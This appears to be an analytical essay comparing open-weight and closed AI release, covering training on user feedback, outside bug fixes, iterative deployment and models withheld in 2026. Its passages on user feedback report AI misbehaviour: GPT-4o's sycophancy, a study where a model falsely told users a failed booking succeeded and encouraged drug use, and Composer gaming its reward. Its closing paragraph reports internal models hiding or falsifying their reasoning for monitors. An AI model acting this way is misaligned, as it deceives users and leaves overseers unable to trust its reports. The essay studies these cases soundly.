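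A stronger published model saves later developers more work. A government that might want a pause in 2028 therefore has reason to care about what developers publish in 2027, even if those releases don't speed up the frontier in the meantime. The US government has little control over Chinese releases, so whatever Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had already published would still be available when an American pause began.

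## How public use and feedback improve a deployed model

A company that releases a model early also starts learning from its users early. The usual claim is that a system in public use gets better faster than one that only its makers test, because users supply cases, judgements and fixes that the makers lack. This requires that:

1. users ask for things the developer did not think of testing;
2. their reactions show which answers were good;
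3. the developer sees these requests and reactions, or receives a fix that a user has made;
4. it can turn them into a better version sooner than its own staff could have managed with their own test cases.

A model's weights don't change while people use it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that developers normally discard what a model encounters after release, and often can't observe the settings where people use it. A closed developer can observe this use because every request passes through its own computers, whereas an open-weight model often runs on computers operated by someone else.

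### How a closed model learns from use

The process varies between companies, but it usually goes like this:

1. The developer logs users' requests and the model's answers, and filters out private details.
2. It records reactions, such as a thumbs up, a complaint in the next message, or a programmer keeping the code that the model wrote.
3. It turns the reactions into rewards, either directly or by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like.
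4. It trains the model to give answers that earn higher rewards.
5. It runs the new version through a set of tests, then gives it to a small random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of a group using the old version (an A/B test).
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version to everyone. If a problem appears later, it puts the old version back.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. When people have chosen between two answers, A and B, the developer fits the scores with the same curve that CAISI uses to compare models with tasks:

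chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Once the scores fit the choices people actually made, the reward model can judge millions of answers that nobody has read.

OpenAI followed much of this process to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with prompts that people had typed into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts and ranked the models' answers to others. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

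Users supplied only the prompts, and OpenAI paid for the judgements, but the prompts seem to have mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of academic language tasks. On users' prompts, those models beat a simple baseline only 27% and 30% of the time, while InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. Nearly half of the users' prompts were requests for a piece of writing, and fewer than 4% were requests to classify something, a common academic task.

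### Training on what programmers accept

Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, gets the judgements from users too. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the user would accept with probability p, then

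expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs up to two hours to release a version and collect enough reactions for the next step of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the model interrupted them with fewer unwanted ones.

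Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a training environment can imitate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. They therefore collect billions of tokens from real use, calculate rewards from users' responses, update the weights and test the result. This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

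GitHub reports larger gains for its own code completion in *The road to better completions*. The company says that users accepted suggestions from its new custom model 12% more often, and that the amount of suggested text they accepted and kept rose by 20%. It credits programmers' feedback with guiding the work.

These are the companies' own figures, and they compare a new version with an old one. They don't show what the same engineers would have achieved in the same time without any users, so they are stronger evidence that feedback helps than that it is faster than in-house work.

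The food-delivery company Meituan wanted to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service with its own 31-billion-weight model. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, first trained the model on records of the existing service. An inspection then found mistakes in 6.42% of its test conversations, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Next they let the model serve real customers and trained it on its own mistakes. After five rounds the rate was 1.97%, and customers were about as satisfied as with GPT-5.4. Training on the old records had not been enough because the model made different mistakes from the system that produced those records.

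A stronger model from another company looked for the deployed model's mistakes, identified their causes and wrote corrections. Customers mainly supplied the situations in which those mistakes occurred, and their ratings did not drive the improvement.

### How outsiders improve an open model

The developer of an open model cannot see how people use it on other computers unless someone sends back the data. For example, RLinf's developers, who make an open-source training system, wanted to copy Cursor's method using an open coding assistant called Continue. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, they first had to modify Continue because the standard version did not report whether users accepted its suggestions.

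But outsiders can inspect an open model's files and repair faults. On 10 January 2025 Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning, published four bug fixes for Phi-4, a new Microsoft model with 14 billion weights. Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) explains that the files named the wrong marker for the end of an answer. They also used the same marker for the end of a text and for padding, the filler that makes training examples equally long. Training software ignores padding, so anyone who fine-tuned Phi-4 could get a model that kept writing after it had finished its answer.

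Unsloth also compressed the model. The model's 14 billion weights take up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 7 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Unsloth kept the most sensitive parts at 16 bits, which used about 10% more memory than compressing everything, and reported that this version scored nearly as well as the full one on a public leaderboard. It also reported that its software fine-tuned Phi-4 twice as fast as the usual tools and with 70% less memory.

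Microsoft used Unsloth's bug fixes. In the discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a Microsoft employee called Unsloth's post "really helpful", ran extra tests and added the changes to the official files. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a user complained that this took almost a month, and that by then many people had faulty copies they would probably never update. Compressed copies made by other people had to be checked separately. In *Update*, eleius asked the maker of one whether it needed the fix, and the maker had already included most of it.

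The repair also introduced a new fault. According to a later bug report on Hugging Face, Phi-4 has two ways of marking the end of an answer, but the official settings now recognised only one. After correctly answering that Paris is the capital of France, the model had a 72% probability of producing the unrecognised marker, after which it could continue with unrelated text until it reached its length limit. Outsiders found this mistake too, and proposed restoring the missing marker.

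OpenAI's gpt-oss models received similar attention in August 2025. Unsloth's release notes, *August 2025 v2* (2025), say that its software could fine-tune the models on texts more than eight times as long as other tools could handle, at more than 1.5 times the speed and with less than half the memory. Unsloth also corrected errors in public software for running the models. Nothing public shows that OpenAI adopted any of this for its own training. Google has accepted some outside help with Gemma 4, its 2026 open-weight model. A change log reproduced by Palo Alto Networks lists several corrections to the code that formats conversations, and at least one is credited partly to someone who seems to work outside Google. The log gives no measured gains.

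Most of this work makes a model's existing abilities available on cheaper hardware and with fewer errors. That speeds up adoption, which open models need. In its 2026 survey, Mozilla found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who used open models complained more often about maintenance (24%) and difficult deployment (23%) than about poor performance (17%).

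### Who gets the data and who can undo a mistake

The table compares a closed model with an open-weight model that many different companies run.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees requests and reactions | The developer | Whoever runs each copy |
| Who can experiment | The developer's staff, and outsiders within the limits of the API | Anyone with enough compute |
| Who can repair a fault | The developer, for everyone at once | Anyone, but only in their own copy |
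| Who can withdraw a bad version | The developer | Nobody, once people have downloaded it |

A developer can publish a model's weights and also run a popular service. Meta published Llama 3.1, then built on it to make the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta went through 15 versions, training on conversations from these apps. In week-long tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased both the number of people using the characters and how much they used them. The largest increases were 8.8% in the number of users and 19.4% in how much they used the characters. Meta got this feedback because it owned the apps, and people who had downloaded Llama contributed nothing to it.

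The company that receives users' feedback can also be different from the one that built the base model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but Cursor receives programmers' reactions to it.

### Whether feedback favours closed developers

Nathan Lambert, who calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates, has become more worried that user data will favor closed developers. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), he was surprised that closed developers' extra compute, purchased data and user data had given them only "relatively fine margins" over open models. A few months later, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicted that use would matter more. Developers increasingly improve models by letting them attempt tasks, and people bring real tasks from their jobs to tools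 like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their developers could train directly on users' reactions. Lambert called this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate.

How large this advantage is depends partly on how much use a developer needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d in a rate p, an A/B test needs roughly this many observations in each group:

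n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If 70% of Composer's edits normally stayed in users' code, a 2.28% relative rise would bring this to about 71.6%. Cursor could detect that difference with about 13,000 edits per group, which even a small company could collect.

Measuring changes in rarer reactions requires far more users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. One version raised this rate by 9.7%. By the same formula, detecting that rise takes about 1.7 million messages per group.

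Training on reactions also takes more data than measuring them, and Cursor says it needs large batches because the reactions are so noisy. But Moonshot and DeepSeek have their own busy services, so they can do much of what Lambert describes. They do lose some feedback by publishing weights, because Moonshot doesn't see the reactions of customers who use K3 through another host.

Developers without a popular service can partly make up for the missing feedback with public data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no ratings. It uses the user's next message, such as a correction, to compute how the model would have answered if it had been given that message in advance. Training then moves the model's original answer in that direction. When the researchers trained a model this way on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, it got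 better at following instructions without losing other abilities. However, a public collection becomes outdated, and it contains reactions to other models' mistakes.

### When users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that training a model on users' approval can make it worse. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so ratings may have been only part of the cause.

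OpenAI's tests looked good before the launch, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval the model had been trained to elicit. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

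The episode is also some evidence that public use helps improve a model. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Two days of wide use had exposed a problem that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI could then correct it for every user, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

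Meta had a similar problem. Training its chatbot to earn heart emojis brought in up to 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and with too much of this training it began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" The one unsuccessful version of Meta's characters had also become too closely fitted to its reward model. The reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' prompts but only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal ones, and users chatted with it slightly less. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. They also rely mainly on trained annotators, because signals from users are too noisy.

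Training on user feedback can also teach a model to deceive and manipulate users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded this. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The model identified them from their background and behaved well with everybody else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed it too.

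Other AI models played the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. The experiments show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead. Cursor noticed both and changed the rewards. Its engineers argue that real users make cheating easier to detect, because they complain when their work doesn't get done. That is plausible for programming, where bad code usually fails visibly, but a user whose flight was never booked may not find out until they reach the airport.

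### Tuning to public votes

Developers can also collect judgements from a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

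The Arena leaderboard also gave closed developers more data. A company that served its model through its own API received every prompt sent to that model, while one whose model ran on someone else's computers could usually request only 20% of them. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, and 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data help by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training set. The Arena test used real prompts from the site and measured how often another AI model rated the fine-tuned model's answers above those of a small Llama model. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.

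| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on the Arena test | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on data from the Arena more than doubled the model's success there but did not improve its general knowledge. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the Arena's leaderboard, so they had a reason to criticise it. But the experiment's result doesn't depend on their complaints about fairness.

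### A better product or a more capable model

Most of the gains in these cases made the product better without making the model much more capable. Judged by contractors' preferences, training InstructGPT on feedback improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. But it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, so the training had not given it the general abilities of a model a hundred times as large. Meituan's model made far fewer mistakes after five rounds of training, but the share of simulated cases it handled correctly rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's share.

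Cursor's larger improvements in programming ability had other causes. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by applying 20 times as much reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its existing training problems. Cursor can release a version every five hours, but programming ability doesn't necessarily improve that quickly.

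Feedback could still help a developer build a more capable successor. The requests a model fails at show which skills it lacks, and engineers can turn those requests into training tasks. As users give models jobs that last for days, their judgment of the finished work may become more informative than any test the developer could write. This is the most promising part of Lambert's argument, but so far it is mostly a prediction.

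User data would have to improve models a lot to change the date of the next frontier model by much. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, user data would have to help as much as 41% more compute to bring that model forward by three months. No leading developer has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in whether they were trained with user data. In the small experiments with the Arena and WildChat, user data made models better at what users ask for and left their other abilities about the same.

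The gap between open and closed models is another, weaker indication of how much user data helps. Closed models have handled most of the world's use, so if user data gave their developers a large and growing advantage, open models should have fallen further behind. The average gap was still about four months in early 2026. However, distillation may have hidden some of the advantage by giving open developers what closed developers had learned from their users.

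A developer can get all of this feedback by offering an API, without publishing the model's weights. If it does publish them, outsiders fix problems and find cheaper ways to run the model, which speeds up adoption. But some users then go to other hosts, so the developer learns less from them. If Lambert is right about the value of those users, a company like Moonshot will improve its next model slightly more slowly because it published the last one.

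## Whether frequent release makes progress more gradual

OpenAI releases models early and often, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*, partly to learn from users and partly because it believes people cope better with many small advances than with one large one. It argues that a developer who holds models back makes a sudden, disruptive change more likely later. This argument is about the size of each advance the public sees, not how soon a given model is built. Frequent release could make each advance smaller while also causing the most powerful models to be built sooner.

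### From staged release to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. By May OpenAI was calling its approach *staged release*. It would publish a family of models from small to large, leaving time between releases for people to examine each model, discuss what it meant for society and see its effects. The first model was 8% of the full size. The next two were about a quarter and a half of the full size, and then came the full model.

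Outside researchers studied the models between releases. A team at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the models' text was, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last two scores were so close that OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI completed its staged release to give later developers a full example to learn from.

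OpenAI had already trained the largest GPT-2 when it released the smallest, so releasing the models in stages changed when the public got each one but not when OpenAI built it.

In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* turned the practice into a general policy. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Experts have mostly been wrong about how AI would develop, so nobody can plan for powerful models in the abstract.
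2. If developers release successively stronger models, people and governments can learn from each one while mistakes are still cheap.
3. If developers hold models back, the first one that people meet will be far stronger than anything they know, and they may get only one chance to handle it well.
4. A gradual transition is therefore safer than a sudden one.

OpenAI added that it would significantly change this policy if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race". Scott Alexander criticized this statement in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, comparing it to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

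Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use. OpenAI now described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that came from the older view.

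Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's May 2019 text supports him, since it gives much the same reasons as the later policy. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the new statement made the company more inclined to release a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

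The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI hadn't made clear what "continuous" meant for the pace of development. The complaint is fair, because progress can be continuous and still very fast.

### Unreleased models and unused chips

People who warn of an *overhang* can mean either of two things. One is a stock of finished models that a developer keeps to itself. Releasing models more often reduces that stock.

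The other is a *compute overhang*, a stock of chips that developers could use for much larger training runs than they have yet attempted. Sam Altman wrote in the 2023 statement that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. He reasoned that if it came soon, developers would have fewer spare chips for a sudden leap.

Suppose that capability grows by 1 unit a month. When it reaches 12 units, all developers stop training for six months while factories keep making chips. Developers then have more chips, and capability grows by 1.5 units a month. It reaches 24 units in month 26, only two months later than it would have without the pause. Once training resumes, the growth from 12 to 24 units takes eight months instead of 12. The pause makes things worse overall if the later months are more valuable, as they might be to safety researchers, who would have stronger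 models to study.

The result depends on growth resuming at 1.5 units a month after the pause. Companies that can't train might cancel their chip orders, and if growth then resumed at 1 unit a month, the pause would delay everything by the full six months.

The compute overhang is an argument for building models sooner, not for releasing them, because only training uses up spare chips. A developer that trained just as fast in secret would reduce the overhang by the same amount.

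### Smaller steps, earlier arrival

Now suppose nobody pauses. A developer's best model still improves by 1 unit a month, and the developer chooses how often to release it.

| Growth per month (units) | Time between releases | Size of each public step (units) | Month in which the developer reaches 24 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 1 | 24 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 24 |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 1.2 | 20 |
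| 0.8 | 6 months | 4.8 | 30 |
| 1.2 | no release until 24 units | 24 | 20 |

In the first two cases the developer builds at the same speed, and the only difference is that monthly release gives the public smaller jumps than 6 units. But frequent release may also bring in revenue and attention that raise growth to 1.2 units a month. The 24-unit model then arrives four months earlier, and people have 10 months instead of 12 between the 12-unit and 24-unit models, although the steps are still small.

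OpenAI (2020) itself described such an effect, writing that its API brought in money for research and also pushed it to focus on "advancing the technology". However, a developer can spend some of the money on safety, or raise just as much from investors without releasing anything. The objection is also weaker for open weights, which attract attention too but earn less than paid access and may take revenue away from the closed developers at the frontier.

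More frequent releases may not make each step much smaller if progress speeds up at the same time. By Segreto's count, OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 35 in the first half of 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier advanced by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has advanced by 14 a year since. Progress over 103 days at the old rate is about 1.7 points, and over 35 days at the new rate it is about 1.3, so the average step may have shrunk by only a fifth even though OpenAI released models three times as often.

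### Whether the argument carries over to weights

OpenAI developed its policy of frequent release mainly for models that run on its own computers. But in a March 2024 comment to the US government, it wrote that it had seen the benefits "across both product releases and weight releases". The release of GPT-2's weights in stages partly supports this. The comment's best example of learning after release, though, involves closed models. OpenAI and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and ended their access, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

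A developer can end a stage of an API release if the results are bad, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already released, so it can only cancel the next stage. A careful developer would therefore want smaller stages, or longer waits between them, when it releases weights.

A developer would also have to keep the unreleased weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service for a while before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

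Open release lets anyone run and test a model, which gives people plenty of direct experience, but seldom their first experience of what such a model can do. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, the public had already been able to use the stronger Claude Fable 5 for nearly seven weeks. People could now run a very good model with no company watching or refusing requests. Society had to adapt to weaker safeguards, and a gradual rise in ability does little to prepare anyone for that.

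Open models can also reduce the jump the public sees when a closed developer releases capability it has held back. Suppose the closed developer in the example releases only once a year, in steps of 12 units, and an open developer publishes a model every month that is 4 units behind the closed developer's best internal model. In month 23, the best public model is the open one, at 19 units. When the closed developer releases its 24-unit model a month later, the best public model improves by 5 units instead of 12. By OpenAI's own reasoning, this counts in favour of open release.

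By the same arithmetic, a developer that holds a model back because it is dangerous gains only four months before an equally capable open model appears. It may gain more time if the open developer depends on distillation, which requires collecting answers from a model the open developer can use. The lag would then grow while the model is held back, and so would the eventual step.

### Models held back in 2026

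On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with strict safeguards around biology and chemistry. The frontier advances by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or about 2.4 points in nine weeks, so the delay probably added little to the jump in capability that the public saw.

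Moonshot unveiled K3 about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay published before K3's weights were available, argues that closed developers can no longer assume that nobody else will have a capability they withhold. For each new capability, they should ask how they would act if they expected it to be public in two months. The essay also expresses doubt that a trusted-partner programme can grow from 100 companies to 10,000, which matters because withholding a model from honest companies does harm if attackers will soon have an equivalent.

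K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than the best closed models, so it was not an open equivalent of Mythos. GLM-5.3 came closer in August, a little over four months after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's partners therefore had two months when few others could use such a model. They then had two more months when attackers could reach one mainly through Anthropic's own service, where the company could refuse requests and close accounts.

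How much this helped depends on how many flaws the partners repaired and how many of their customers installed the repairs. Outsiders could benefit without using Mythos Preview, because an update to a web browser protects everyone who installs it. A company that had written its own software gained much less, since it couldn't use the model to look for flaws in that software.

Two other models were delayed in 2026. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In September OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Within two months it was offering GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay does not seem to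 have held up later models for long.

By November, the companies' unreleased capability had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and even whether to train new ones.

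A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. If internal models speed up research and nobody outside the company can use them, the result resembles the last row of the table, with fast growth followed by one very large step.

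Unreleased models can also do harm. Mills attributes that year's break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Unlike the Mythos restriction, such a delay can slow the building of models.

Some at OpenAI now also want models to be built more slowly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026). In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it wants the world to be able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that society's defences can keep up. Slower building is represented in the table by a growth rate of 0.8. Even with releases only twice a year, the steps are then smaller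 than at a growth rate of 1, and the 24-unit model arrives six months later.

### Whether anyone uses the time

Releasing models in smaller steps helps only if people use the time between releases to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, and notes that in four years models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

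The GPT-2 episode gives some support to this pessimism. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman wrote in 2019 that he would probably have favoured delaying release by a fixed number of months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. He didn't, so he defended withholding the model altogether, even though he expected others to copy it within months. OpenAI's timeline of the six months after it first announced the model lists a dinner on publication norms, testimony to Congress and several papers, but no new law. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

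Governments moved faster in 2026. Soon after Fable 5 came out, the Trump administration banned its export, saying that users could too easily get around the limits on its hacking abilities. The request about GPT-5.6 came the same month. Officials were responding to a model that people could test, much as OpenAI predicts in its policy. The ban may still have been a poor response, since *Moonshot's Red Queen* points out that such a ban works only if America's rivals have no good alternative.

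Extra time seems to help people most when they already know what to do with it. For example, a browser maker with a list of flaws can repair many of them in two months, but a legislature may not have scheduled a hearing in that time.

Secrecy can also do harm, because people can't prepare for something they don't understand. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. A foreign government could easily pay that for a disinformation campaign, but most people who might help detect the campaign could not. He concluded that release would bring malicious use sooner and that withholding the model would leave fewer defences, and he didn't know which was worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not the public.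 It blamed this for misleading coverage, including the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

A developer can reveal something about a model without releasing it. OpenAI's 2025 statement suggests that if a model is too dangerous, the company might release technologies the model has developed. Similarly, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone who read the news learned that the model existed and was extraordinarily good at mathematics.

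But outsiders then see only what the company chooses to show them. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The public learned this from employees who talked to a reporter, and could not have learned it from a proof.
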